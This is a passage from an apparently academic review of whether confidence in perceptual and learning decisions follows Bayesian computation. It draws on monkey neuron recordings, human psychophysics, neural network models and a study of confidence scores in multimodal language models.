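Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, tested whether monkeys' confidence fits this account. Two monkeys watched moving dots for between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds and reported their direction by looking at one of two targets. On half the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward, about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys did not know whether this safe option would appear, so they had to judge the direction on every trial.

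The monkeys took the safe option more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they declined it, they were more accurate than on similar trials where it was not offered. This also held when the researchers replayed identical dot patterns, so the monkeys must have used something internal that varied from trial to trial, not just how difficult the stimulus looked.

The researchers recorded 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of the parietal cortex. These neurons fire more as evidence builds up for one target and less as it builds up for the other. On trials where the monkey went on to take the safe option, their firing tended to stay at an intermediate level even before that option appeared. Firing varied too little across trials for this level to be an average of trials with high and low firing. Random fluctuations in firing predicted whether the monkey would take the safe option,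 even when the motion was identical.

Kiani and Shadlen modelled the behaviour as a drift-diffusion process in which the monkey takes the safe option when the log odds of being correct, given the accumulated evidence and the elapsed time, fall below a criterion. They fitted the model's three parameters to the monkeys' accuracy on trials without a safe option and to how often the monkeys took the safe option when it was offered. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the monkeys declined the safe option, explaining 95% of the variation.

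The prediction is impressive, but it does not show that the monkeys computed the log odds, because the firing follows the running total, which an observer using raw evidence would need too. Kiani and Shadlen suggest that monkeys could learn by association which combinations of firing and elapsed time lead to a reward. *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence* describes a model by Wei and Wang that uses only the difference in activity between two groups of neurons at the time of the decision. The model reproduces, at least qualitatively, how accuracy and response times vary with confidence.

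More recent recordings leave the same question open. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded many of these neurons at once and found that their activity shortly before a monkey reported its choice contained information about whether the choice was correct. Any useful confidence signal would contain this information, however the brain computed it.

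### Delaying a decision

Slow decisions tend to be hard, so a link between decision time and confidence could just reflect difficulty. *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) tested whether decision time affects confidence independently of difficulty.

Six people watched moving dots for as long as they liked, then made a single eye movement to one of two bars. Their choice of bar reported whether the motion was up or down, and where they looked along it reported how confident they were. For motion of a given strength, people were less confident when they took longer to decide. They were also more confident when the motion was stronger, even when decision times were the same. In five of the six people, confidence on errors also rose with the strength of the motion.

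In a second experiment with five people, the researchers delayed decisions by replaying the preceding frames in reverse for 160 milliseconds on half of the trials with the weakest motion. This roughly cancelled the evidence those frames had given. People didn't notice the change, but they took about 223 milliseconds longer to answer on average. Their accuracy did not change detectably (p = 0.48), and the pooled data were sufficient to detect a drop of about 4.5 percentage points. Their confidence fell by about as much as predicted from the extra time.

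A Bayesian observer should also lose confidence when a decision takes longer, even if accuracy stays the same. If the thresholds are fixed, accuracy at a given drift rate does not depend on decision time. With a threshold of 2 and a drift rate of 0.5, for instance, fast and slow decisions are both right 88% of the time. But the observer does not know the drift rate, so a slow decision gives them reason to think the trial was hard, even when the experimenters can see that difficulty has not changed. With η = 1, delaying the decision from t = 1 to t = 3 lowers the posterior from 0.92 to 0.84.

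The experiment is good evidence that decision time itself affects confidence, though only five people took part. It does not show how they used time, because someone who simply subtracted a penalty for time would also have lost confidence after the delay. Kiani and colleagues describe time as a computational shortcut, which the brain could learn to use because slow decisions are more often wrong.

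In the simplest drift-diffusion model, x is always at the threshold when people decide, so motion strength should not affect confidence once decision time is known, but in these results it did. Kiani and colleagues therefore used a model with two partly independent totals that race to a threshold. The losing total varies from trial to trial, and confidence is higher the further behind it is. Calder-Travis and colleagues offer another explanation that keeps a single total. If the delay between seeing and responding varies, response time is only a rough guide to decision time, and experimenters can infer decision time better if they also know the motion strength.

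### Can one running total explain confidence?

Calder-Travis and colleagues asked whether the same running total can explain both choices and confidence. They analysed data from 48 people, who each did 640 trials. In each trial, people judged which of two flickering clouds contained more dots on average, then rated their confidence on a scale from "definitely wrong" to "definitely correct". The number of dots in each cloud changed every 50 milliseconds. The average difference was always about 90 dots, but individual trials could be easier or harder by chance.

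In some blocks, people answered whenever they were ready. In others, they had to wait until the dots disappeared, and the dots stayed on screen for durations that roughly matched the person's own response times in the first kind of block. People learned their score at the end of each block but got no feedback on individual answers.

All the models included evidence that reaches the brain too late to affect the choice but can still affect confidence. On a typical trial, this was the last 300 milliseconds or so before the response. It lets the final total vary even when the thresholds are fixed. The researchers then added different combinations of three features:

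- **Drift rate:** the same on every trial, or varying with how well the observer processes the stimulus.
- **Thresholds:** fixed, or falling as time passes.
- **Confidence:** based on the total alone, on the correct Bayesian calculation, or on a Bayesian calculation with wrong beliefs about how much the trials vary.

Two of the twelve combinations duplicated others, which left ten models. In the Bayesian ones, confidence rises with

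x / (1 − γ + γt)

where x is the evidence for the chosen option and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for time. The formula differs from the earlier one because this observer expects drift rates to vary around a known average, +m or −m, instead of around zero. The total then has a variance of t + η²t², and the log odds are 2mx/(1 + η²t). This ranks trials in the same order as the formula above if γ = η²/(1 + η²). If the observer believes that the drift rate never varies, γ is zero and time has no effect.

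If a single total of evidence triggers a decision when it reaches a threshold, evidence from before the decision should add little to confidence once response time is known, because it has already brought the total to the threshold. Late evidence should matter more. Before comparing the models, the researchers confirmed this prediction in trials where people chose their own response times. Early evidence mattered more when the dots disappeared at a set time than it did in those trials.

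To compare the models, the researchers divided each person's ratings into four levels and predicted them from the dots, the choice and the response time. *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks* (Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung, 2023) had derived the approximate formulas they used. Each model had to fit both conditions with the same parameters. The four models with a miscalibrated Bayesian calculation fitted best in cross-validation. A further analysis, which allowed the best model to differ between people, estimated that models of this kind best described about 82% of the population.

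The simplest of the four models has fixed thresholds and a constant drift rate. The table compares it with a calibrated model whose drift rate can vary.

| As the trial gets longer | People choose when to answer | Dots disappear at a set time |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | Falls | Rises |
| People's confidence | Falls | No clear change |
| Confidence, calibrated model | Falls slightly too little | Rises too much |
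| Confidence, miscalibrated model | Falls by the right amount | Roughly constant |

In the second condition, longer viewing gave people more evidence and made them more accurate, so their confidence should have risen, but it didn't. The miscalibrated model accounts for this with a penalty for time large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra evidence. In the simplest model, there should be no penalty because the drift rate never varies.

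The simplest miscalibrated model assigned people's confidence ratings only about 1.3% more probability per trial than the calibrated model in the table, and only about 5% more than guessing among the four levels would. So it captures the average patterns well but leaves most of the trial-to-trial variation in confidence unexplained.

Some penalty for time may also have been justified. In simulations with parameters from the fits to confidence, the simplest model was equally accurate at all response times when its own evidence determined the response time, whereas people were less accurate when they took longer. Drift rates that vary with attention could explain people's drop in accuracy, and a calibrated observer with varying drift rates should take time into account. This would reduce the miscalibration, but the calibrated models that included such variation still fitted worse.

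### What a penalty of the wrong size reveals

The miscalibrated penalty is evidence about performance because it makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. An observer who penalises long trials too heavily gives them low confidence ratings even when the extra viewing time has made the choice more likely to be right.

The error in the penalty's size also helps narrow down the mechanism. People could have arrived at a penalty of the right size by learning it from feedback, inferring it from correct beliefs or using a rule that happened to suit the task. If they had learned from their accuracy in each condition, they should have become more confident with longer viewing when the dots disappeared at a set time. They seem instead to have brought the penalty to the task as an existing belief or habit.

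Calder-Travis and colleagues suggest that people mistook the flicker within trials for differences in difficulty between trials. Such an observer would still follow Bayes' rule, but would use too large a value of η. In the earlier example with x = 2 and a true η of 1, confidence should fall from 0.92 at t = 1 to 0.75 at t = 8. If the observer took η to be 2, confidence would fall more steeply, from 0.96 to 0.76. Drugowitsch and colleagues likewise show that a wrong belief about the spread of difficulties makes an otherwise Bayesian observer miscalibrated.

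A habit of distrusting slow decisions could produce the same error. Calder-Travis and colleagues tested only one non-Bayesian rule, which bases confidence on the total alone, so they did not test heuristics that penalise time. They acknowledge that their study is not strong evidence for a truly Bayesian computation. The exact form of the penalty could rule out some habits. If γ is 0.5, a total of 4 at t = 3 deserves the same confidence as a total of 2 at t = 1, and a total of 2 at t = 3 the same as a total of 1 at t = 1. A rule that subtracts a fixed penalty per unit of time would need a penalty of 1 to match the first pair but 0.5 to match the second. However, someone could divide the evidence by a function of time out of habit, with no notion of probability.

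A more direct test would be to change people's beliefs about difficulty. Experimenters could tell one group that every trial is equally hard and another that difficulty varies widely, then show both groups the same stimuli without feedback. If people infer difficulty from time, the first group should apply a smaller penalty than the second from the start, provided they believe the instructions. If the penalty is a fixed habit, the instructions should make no difference.

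## Do confidence reports use uncertainty and prior knowledge?

When confidence departs from the Bayesian prediction, the observer may be applying Bayes' rule to a wrong estimate of sensory uncertainty or a wrong prior. Adler and Ma showed that people allow for sensory uncertainty when it comes from low contrast. But people can see that contrast is low, so they may be relying on having learned that faint pictures are hard to judge, rather than on any access to the noise in their own brains.

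### Uncertainty in the visual cortex

Geurts, Ling and Jehee (2024), in *Pupil-Linked Arousal Modulates Precision of Stimulus Representation in Cortex*, kept the contrast the same on every trial and estimated uncertainty from brain activity. Thirty-two people each did between 440 and 520 trials in an MRI scanner. On each trial, they saw a striped patch, which could have any tilt, for 1.5 seconds. Six seconds later, they rotated a bar to match the tilt, then moved a dot along a scale to show how confident they were. Their answers were off by 5.8 degrees on average.

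The researchers used the responses of up to 2,000 voxels (small cubes of tissue) in the first three areas of the visual cortex. They modelled each voxel's average response as a weighted sum of eight bell-shaped curves, each peaking at a different tilt. They also modelled noise around that average, some shared by all the voxels, some specific to each voxel, and some shared by voxels that prefer similar tilts. The model gives the probability of any activity pattern at each tilt. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to turn the pattern on a single trial into a probability for every tilt.

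The prior is flat because all tilts were equally common. The width of the resulting distribution is the decoded uncertainty, and it is large if many tilts could have produced the pattern. The researchers always fitted the model to some of a person's trials and used it to decode others.

The decoded tilt correlated with the real one at 0.60. To check that the width of the decoded distribution was also informative, the researchers sorted each person's trials into ten groups by decoded uncertainty. People's answers varied more in the groups with higher uncertainty, but the correlation was only 0.13 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.25). It fell to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant when they left out one person with an extreme value. It rose to 0.16 when they instead left out trials with implausibly wide distributions.

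In an earlier analysis of the same recordings, the group found that people reported higher confidence when the decoded distribution was narrower. Confidence did not vary detectably with the overall strength of the response in visual cortex, with eye position or with blinking, so people were not just noticing, for example, that their eyes had been closed. Activity in the insula, anterior cingulate and prefrontal cortex varied with both decoded uncertainty and confidence, and partly accounted for the link between them.

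We should expect any link between decoded uncertainty and reported confidence to look weak on single trials, because decoded uncertainty also includes noise from the scanner. For example, people judge diagonal tilts much less precisely than nearly horizontal or vertical ones, yet the trial-by-trial correlation between decoded uncertainty and the distance from horizontal or vertical was only 0.025. The size of a correlation in these data is therefore a poor guide to how heavily people rely on their uncertainty.

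Geurts and colleagues also recorded the size of people's pupils, which widen with alertness. Pupils were larger on trials with low decoded uncertainty, and this difference began before the patch appeared. Pupils were also larger on trials with high confidence, starting about half a second after the patch appeared. The researchers concluded that alertness makes the brain's representation of the tilt more precise, which in turn raises confidence. But alertness might also raise confidence directly. Confidence would then correlate with decoded uncertainty even if people didn't read that uncertainty from the visual cortex.

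Even if people do base their confidence on this uncertainty, the result does not show that they apply Bayes' rule. The researchers used the rule to decode the activity, but the brain does not have to. Each trial yields a single width for the decoded distribution, and any rule that lowers confidence as the width increases ranks the trials in the same order. All tilts were also equally likely, so observers had no useful prior knowledge to combine with the evidence. If most tilts had been within about 10 degrees of vertical, an observer with a noise of 10 degrees should have had a posterior with a spread of only about 7 degrees. Bayesian confidence would then have to depend on this narrower posterior and not just on the noise.

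Experimenters also have no independent measure of a person's uncertainty to check the decoder against. They know the true tilt on each trial, but they can check decoded uncertainty only indirectly, through how much people's answers vary. Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out that uncertainty is harder to study than other things the brain represents because it is a property of the observer's representation of the world.

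### Noise that people miss

People may be less aware of noise that arises after sensory processing. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) separated this later noise from sensory noise in six experiments. People saw a ring of eight striped patches and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from horizontal. Lowering the contrast made each patch harder to see, which added "encoding noise". Giving the patches different tilts, with a standard deviation of up to 10 degrees, made them harder to average, which added "integration noise".

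The experiment had three conditions: clear patches with identical tilts, faint patches with identical tilts, and clear patches with varied tilts. Accuracy was almost the same in the second and third conditions, about 12% lower than in the first. A person who knew about all their own noise should therefore have been equally cautious in both.

In the first two experiments, with 20 people each, participants sometimes got a cue indicating that one answer had a 75% chance of being right. A Bayesian observer relies on such a cue more when the evidence is noisier. Compared with the easy condition, participants relied on the cue more when the patches were faint but less when the tilts varied.

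An observer who allows for encoding noise but not integration noise would make this mistake. In the table, the average tilt is always +1 or −1, and the noise is 1 in the easy condition and 2 in the other two. The second observer still believes the noise is 1 when the tilts vary. The cue's effect is how far it moves the boundary between the two answers, in units of the true noise.

| Condition | Accuracy without a cue | Confidence without a cue, unaware observer | Effect of cue, aware observer | Effect of cue, unaware observer |
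|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, identical tilts | 84% | 84% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Faint, identical tilts | 69% | 69% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Clear, varied tilts | 69% | 88% | 1.10 | 0.27 |

The aware observer's average confidence equals its accuracy in every row. The unaware observer is overconfident when the tilts vary because it treats measurements that noise has pushed far from zero as strong evidence.

In the second experiment, people also estimated the probability that each choice was correct, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest estimates. They were equally accurate with varied tilts and faint patches but more confident with varied tilts, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy. In the third experiment, 18 people could either make the judgement or skip it and get "correct" feedback with a probability of 75%. They skipped it less often when the tilts varied than when the patches were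 faint. Offering this option avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, but the evidence is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the ratings).

People were somewhat less confident with varied tilts than in the easy condition, which does not fit the table, since the unaware observer should be slightly more confident. Herce Castañón and colleagues attribute this to response times, because variability had no further effect on confidence once they accounted for how long people took. So people seem to have picked up some, but not all, of the extra difficulty from how slowly they responded.

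The researchers' best account is a Bayesian model that leaves out integration noise. They estimated each person's noise from trials without an informative cue and added no free parameters to explain the overconfidence. In this model, people apply the right rule but underestimate their noise. However, someone who merely lowered their confidence for faint pictures and slow answers would make similar errors. In the first two experiments, people also got feedback after every choice and still did not learn to be more cautious with varied tilts. This is hard to explain if people learn confidence by noticing how often they are right.

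### Prior knowledge that favours one answer

If people combined the prior and the evidence into one posterior and based both their choices and their confidence on it, a prior would affect both equally. *Prior information differentially affects discrimination decisions and subjective confidence reports* (Constant, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) tested this in three experiments. In the first, 21 people judged whether each of two clouds of dots was moving left or right, then rated their confidence in the second judgement. The researchers told them that the second cloud would move right if their first answer was correct and left if it was wrong. Someone who was 80% sure of their first answer should therefore have begun the second judgement with a prior of 80% for "right".

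This let the researchers vary both the prior and the evidence by changing how clearly the dots moved. They paired trials on which the first cloud was clearer with trials on which the second was clearer, using the same two levels of clarity. A Bayesian observer would have equally good information about the second answer in both cases. The table shows how often people got the second answer right.

| Clarity of the two clouds | First cloud clearer | Second cloud clearer |
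|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 70% | 72% |
| Low and high | 76% | 79% |
| Medium and high | 81% | 84% |

People did slightly better when more of the information came from the second cloud, so they gave the prior too little weight in their choices. Their confidence was about the same in both conditions when they were right, but when they were wrong, it was lower if the first cloud had been clearer. The difference was 3.2 points at the highest level of information (95% interval 1.5 to 4.9). For comparison, confidence at that level was 10.7 points higher on correct trials than on errors.

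To see why this suggests a heavier weight on the prior, suppose that the prior for "right" is 80%, or log odds of 1.39, and the second cloud gives evidence for "left" with log odds of 1. A Bayesian observer would choose right, which is ahead by 0.39. Someone who gave the prior half its proper weight would have only 0.69 for right against 1 for left, and would choose left. If this person then used the full prior for confidence, they would give their own answer a probability of only 40%, so the prior information they underweighted when choosing would help them recognise a likely mistake.

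The evidence from average confidence is mixed. One test of the overall pattern fell short of significance (p = 0.07), but a Bayesian test favoured the pattern by about 71 to 1. A second measure, the M-ratio, supports the pattern. It compares how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given how accurate their choices are. The M-ratio was 0.87 when the first cloud was clearer and 0.71 when the second was, as we would expect if people used some prior information in their confidence reports that they had failed to use in their choices.

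Two later experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. The pattern remained when people had to wait two seconds before making the second choice, so they weren't using the prior more in confidence just because they had longer to think. It also remained in the third experiment, where an explicit cue gave the probabilities in place of people's own first answers, so distrust of those answers doesn't explain it either. When Constant and colleagues fitted a model with separate weights, the prior was underweighted in both choices and confidence, but less so in confidence.

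People bring some priors to the laboratory from everyday life. In *Priors for natural image statistics inform confidence in perceptual decisions*, West, A-Izzeddin and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which way up small patches of natural scenes belonged, and how confident they were. They compared simple visual features of each patch with the average distribution of those features across many natural images. Both the judgements and the confidence ratings agreed with a prior based on that average. This is evidence that confidence draws on long experience, but it does not show that people gave the prior its proper weight, because they could simply have been more confident when a patch looked typical.

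Constant, Filevich and Mamassian (2025), in *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, compared the weights more directly by using people's tendency to see ambiguous movement as slow. This tendency probably comes from living among objects that mostly stay still. When a set of parallel lines moves behind a round window and their ends are hard to see, many combinations of speed and direction fit the image. Movement 60 degrees away from a right angle to the lines would require twice the speed of movement at a right angle, which is the slowest possibility and the one people tend to see.

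On each trial, people saw two such displays and judged whether the lines in each were moving towards a blue or an orange region. They then said which of the two judgements was more likely to be correct. In one condition, the slowest direction lay 35 degrees inside one of the regions, so the prior favoured that colour. In the other condition, the prior favoured neither colour. The prior was strong, and in the main experiment it shifted by about 21 degrees the point at which people chose the two colours equally often.

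The researchers tried to choose directions of movement that would give equally consistent choices in both conditions. If confidence used only the posterior behind the choices, people should then have had no preference between the two. But choices were more consistent when the prior helped. The researchers estimated that those choices would have to be less consistent by 1.47 in log odds for confidence to be equal. For example, people would have been as confident in a display for which they chose the expected colour 57% of the time with the prior's help as in one for which they chose it 85% of the time without it.

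In the model that explained this best, confidence adds a bonus for evidence that agrees with the prior to the posterior that determines the choice, so the prior counts once in the choice and again in the confidence. The experiment did not include displays in which the prior pointed to the wrong colour, so it cannot show whether confidence falls by a similar amount when the evidence contradicts the prior.

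### Prior knowledge that favours neither answer

Gunniya Prakash and colleagues, whose abstract reported that confidence seemed unaffected by prior information, studied a different kind of prior. People judged whether a noisy pattern was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from 45 degrees and reported high or low confidence. In some blocks of 120 trials, the pattern could have any of a range of orientations with equal probability. In other blocks, it had one of two orientations, on opposite sides of 45 degrees. A cue told people which kind of block they were in.

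Both answers were equally likely beforehand, so a Bayesian observer would choose the same way in every block, but its confidence would change a lot between blocks. The table shows the posterior for two measurements, each one standard deviation of the noise away from 45 degrees.

| Measurement and noise | Wide range of orientations | Only 1° either side | Only 4° either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°, σ = 2° | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
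| 4°, σ = 4° | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

People's choices were close to the Bayesian prediction, but their confidence was not. In judging their confidence, they took account of the noise but ignored which orientations were possible. An observer who divided the distance by σ, as Boundy-Singer and colleagues propose, would do the same. This rule agrees with Bayes' rule only in the first of the three columns.

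The result seems to contradict the studies in which priors affected confidence more than choices, but those priors made one answer more likely, whereas this one changed only how strongly a given measurement supported an answer. Announcing a task's difficulty also changes only the strength of that support, and Xue and colleagues found that people barely moved their confidence criteria when told the difficulty. People may be able to add support for an answer from any source, yet be poor at recalculating what their evidence means when the range of possible stimuli changes. Varying both kinds of prior in the same people would test this.

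### Confidence in what people have learned

Prior knowledge can also build up during a task. In *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning*, 24 people estimated the probability of the next event in a sequence and reported how confident they were in the estimate. Their estimates correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian learner at 0.62, but their confidence correlated with the learner's at only 0.23. Both people and the ideal learner were more confident when the estimated probability was close to 0 or 1. This effect was about a third as large in people (0.21 against 0.64), although some of the gap could come from noise in the ratings.

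In reward learning, confidence in how much an option is worth is also distinct from confidence in having chosen the better option. A Bayesian learner's confidence in an option's worth is the precision of its estimate. If the rewards from an option have a standard deviation of s, the uncertainty about their average after n rewards is roughly s/√n. After 100 rewards, this is 0.5 if s is 5, and 4 if s is 40. A learner whose confidence depended only on the number of rewards would be equally confident in both cases.

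In two experiments by Quandt and colleagues, with 62 and 60 people, each person saw 100 rewards from an option and then rated their confidence in its average value. Confidence fell as the rewards became more spread out. A recent reanalysis compared a Bayesian model with rules based on the number of rewards or on a running estimate of their spread. The Bayesian model best described an estimated 94% and 96% of people in the two experiments. In a data set from Boldt and colleagues, in which 21 people updated their estimates after each reward, it best described an estimated 60%. Someone who divided the square root of the number of rewards by the spread they had seen would produce almost the same ratings without a prior, so these data are better evidence that confidence matches the Bayesian result than that people use Bayesian inference to reach it.

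Confidence in choices followed the Bayesian prediction less closely. Across three experiments, 89 people repeatedly chose between two options and rated their confidence that they had picked the better one. The Bayesian model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.87 when people were right and 0.74 when they were wrong. The model predicted that confidence in wrong choices would fall as people learned, but their ratings did not fall in the same way.

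Suppose someone picks an option that they estimate to be worth 0.1 less than the other, perhaps to find out more about it. If the uncertainty about each value is 0.2, the probability that the choice is correct is 0.36. Once the uncertainty has shrunk to 0.05, the probability falls to 0.08, because the person now has better reason to think the choice was wrong.

A model that mixed the two signals fitted better, with confidence depending partly on the probability of being correct and partly on how precisely the person knows the values overall. Its predictions had correlations with the ratings of 0.93 on correct trials and 0.90 on errors, and it described 65 of the 89 people better than the purely Bayesian model did. It was clearly better in two of the three experiments and tied in the third. The probability of being correct had the larger weight, and people who relied on it more also made better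 choices.

The second signal makes confidence less accurate because the probability of being correct already accounts for the precision of the values. Someone who knows that two options are worth exactly the same should be 50% confident in choosing either, but the mixture would give a higher rating because both values are well known. In the weighted evidence and visibility model of perceptual confidence, a similar error occurs because a clear view of a stimulus raises confidence even in a wrong answer.

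Confidence reports use sensory uncertainty, priors that favour an answer and the precision of learned values, but often give them the wrong weight. People give too little weight to integration noise and to priors they have just been given, and too much to long-held priors and to how well they know the options. Neither a single mistaken belief nor a single quirk in how people use rating scales could produce errors in both directions. A Bayesian observer would need a separate false belief for each error, and so far only the false belief about integration noise has been built into a model that predicts people's errors without extra free parameters.

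## Networks trained without Bayes' rule, and the test of transfer

People could also give information the wrong weight because they have learned responses that suit familiar conditions, instead of computing a posterior on each trial. Artificial neural networks show how far such learning can go, because researchers know exactly what they were trained on. The networks with a positive evidence bias acquired it this way. Others have learned to give almost exactly the Bayesian answer without having Bayes' rule built in.

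### Learning probabilities from correct answers

Suppose a network receives a noisy input and outputs a number q between 0 and 1. It then learns the true category, coded as 1 or 0, and adjusts its connections to reduce the squared error. If inputs of this kind come from category 1 with probability p, the average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The network can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q equals p. Training therefore moves the output towards the posterior probability, even though the network is trained only on correct answers. The same holds for cross-entropy, another common measure of error.

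This result leaves open how large a network must be and how long it must train. Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, found that small networks and fairly short training were enough for many tasks from perception research. Their main networks had 200 hidden units, which are simple processing units between the input and the output. The input imitated groups of sensory neurons that fire randomly, but more strongly when the stimulus is clearer. The only feedback the network received after each trial was the true value or category.

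The researchers used nine tasks, two of which combined parts of the others. For the seven main tasks, they also measured how many hidden units a network needed to come within 10% of optimal performance (15% for visual search). The last column of the table, calculated from their fitted trends, shows how the required number of hidden units grows when the number of input neurons increases tenfold.

| Task | What the network works out | Growth in hidden units |
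|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | A position, from two noisy signals | 1.8 times |
| Coordinate transformation | An object's position relative to the head, from its position relative to the eye and the eye's own position | 3.6 times |
| Tracking over time | The current value of a drifting signal | 1.6 times |
| Categorization | Whether a tilt comes from a narrow or a wide category | No clear change |
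| Causal inference | Whether two signals have the same source | 1.5 times |
| Demixing | Which of four sources are present in a mixture | 2.2 times |
| Visual search | Whether a target is among four items | No clear change |

Earlier networks, designed by hand to carry out Bayesian inference, would need about 100 times as many units as the trained networks for most of these tasks. So a brain could produce confidence that looks Bayesian without special circuits for Bayes' rule.

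Orhan and Ma argue that simple heuristics cannot match their networks, but the heuristics they tested ignored differences in reliability. They did not compare the networks with rules that use σ without computing a posterior. One such rule, the linear rule, is almost as accurate as the Bayesian one in Adler and Ma's Task B, which closely resembles Orhan and Ma's categorization task.

The networks also handled levels of reliability that were absent from their training. For the categorization task, the researchers trained some networks only on very clear stimuli and tested them on less clear ones, much as Adler and Ma did with people. For the cue combination task, they trained one network on just 50 examples, in which the two signals were always equally reliable. When they made one signal up to five times stronger than the other, the network gave the stronger one more weight, and its error was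 only 10.9% above the optimum.

This could come from the way the neurons represent the stimulus, even though it looks like an understanding of reliability. Suppose the first signal produces 30 spikes from neurons whose preferred positions average 2, and the second produces 10 spikes from neurons whose preferred positions average 6. The average over all 40 spikes is 3, which gives the first signal a weight of 0.75. Bayes' rule gives the same weight, because in this model a signal's precision is proportional to its number of spikes. A network that had learned only to pool the spikes would therefore handle new combinations of reliability without estimating how reliable either signal is.

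Orhan and Ma also compared networks with a monkey that had learned the categorization task over many trials. They gave the networks the same sequence of trials, matched the networks' noise to the monkey's, and set the learning rate to fit the monkey's progress. A quadratic rule best described the monkey's choices early in training, and a linear rule did later. The networks tended to go through the same two stages. The linear and quadratic rules that fitted people's ratings so well might therefore describe a system that is still learning the task rather than a formula the brain uses. However, the evidence comes from one monkey, and the networks did not reproduce the learning of six people, who did better than the networks throughout. Those people had seen examples of the categories and heard an explanation of the task before they began.

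### Answer scores in language models

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of Bayesian confidence in four models that accept both images and text. Before such a model answers, it gives every possible next word or letter a score, called a logit. The researchers subtracted the score of one permitted answer from that of the other:

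score(A) − score(B) = log[ p(model answers A) / p(model answers B) ]

The sign of this difference gives the model's choice, and its size is the measure of confidence. The difference has the form of log odds, but these are the odds that the model will give a particular answer, which may differ from the odds that the answer is right.

In three perceptual tasks, the models judged which of two noise patches had the higher contrast, which of two circles was larger, and whether a shape was angular or round. In a memory task, they judged which of two cities had more people. A model always gives the same scores for the same image, so the researchers varied irrelevant details, such as the exact noise pattern or a circle's position, to stand in for noise in the nervous system.

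The table shows how the size of the score difference changed as the evidence got stronger in one of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B. The slopes are not comparable between tasks because each task has its own scale of evidence.

| Task | Slope, correct answers | Slope, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 8.08 | −1.11 |
| Size | 7.21 | −3.70 |
| City populations | 0.30 | −0.15 |

All three show the folded X, as does the shape task. The city result is notable because the model was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons. Even among comparisons of similar difficulty, it was right more often when the score difference was larger.

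The folded X did not appear in every test. In Gemma 3 12B, the score difference on errors in the contrast task stayed flat instead of falling. The pattern was also missing when Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred pictures of simple objects, such as whether two groups contained the same number. As the pictures got sharper, the score difference rose on correct answers but stayed roughly flat or rose slightly on errors. Kumaran and colleagues do not treat the blur results as evidence against Bayesian confidence, because blur removes information without favouring either answer and nobody has worked out what a Bayesian observer should do in that task.

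The researchers conclude that in the simpler tasks, the scores are more than "heuristic preference scores" because they reflect an internal quantity from which the posterior could be computed. But reading the distance from the boundary is itself a heuristic, and it produces the same patterns. They acknowledge that their results do not settle whether the score difference corresponds to a posterior or to raw evidence. To find out, they would have to vary reliability separately from the strength of the evidence. A given score difference should correspond to the same accuracy at every level of reliability only if it reflects a posterior.

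Another experiment gives some reason to doubt that Qwen uses a calibrated probability, at least when it decides whether to answer. The researchers showed the model its own answers from the contrast task and told it to withhold any it did not think had a 60% chance of being correct. It withheld 87.7% of them, mostly those with small score differences. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were right, but so were 91.2% of those it withheld. An observer with calibrated probabilities who followed the instruction would have been right on fewer than 60% of the withheld answers. The model ranked its answers well but did not apply the stated threshold as a probability. The researchers had chosen 60% by trial and error, because looser instructions made the model keep nearly everything and stricter ones made it withhold nearly everything.

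### Stored responses and computed ones

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether perception is Bayesian. An observer could learn by trial and error which response works best in each condition and store the results in a table. With enough practice, this observer would match a Bayesian one in every trained condition.

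One proposed test is transfer, in which an observer faces a new combination of familiar priors, likelihoods and payoffs. An observer who represents these parts separately can combine them and should perform well at once, whereas one who relies on a table of responses has no entry for the new combination.

For example, in the task with two fixed stimuli, +1 and −1, category +1 can have a prior of 0.5 or 0.75, and the noise, σ, can be 1 or 2. The observer knows the prior and noise level on each trial, and trains with feedback on three of the four pairings. The table shows the Bayesian response to a measurement of −1.

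| Prior for +1 | Noise σ | Posterior for +1 | Answer | Confidence | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | −1 | 0.88 | Trained |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.38 | −1 | 0.62 | Trained |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.29 | −1 | 0.71 | Trained |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.65 | +1 | 0.65 | New |

In all three trained pairings, the best response to this measurement is −1. An observer who reused any of those entries for the new pairing, or averaged them, would answer −1. The Bayesian observer should answer +1, because the evidence in that pairing is too weak to overcome the prior.

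Confidence can reveal more than the choice does. A learner might notice that greater noise raised the probability of +1 from 0.12 to 0.38 and that the new prior raised it from 0.12 to 0.29. Adding both increases to the original 0.12 gives 0.55, so this learner would also answer +1, but with a confidence of 0.55 instead of 0.65.

Changing the payoffs would be another test. If a correct −1 earned three points and a correct +1 only one, the Bayesian observer should switch to −1 in the new pairing, which would earn 1.06 points on average instead of 0.65. The posterior would stay the same, so the observer's confidence in the answer −1 should be only 0.35.

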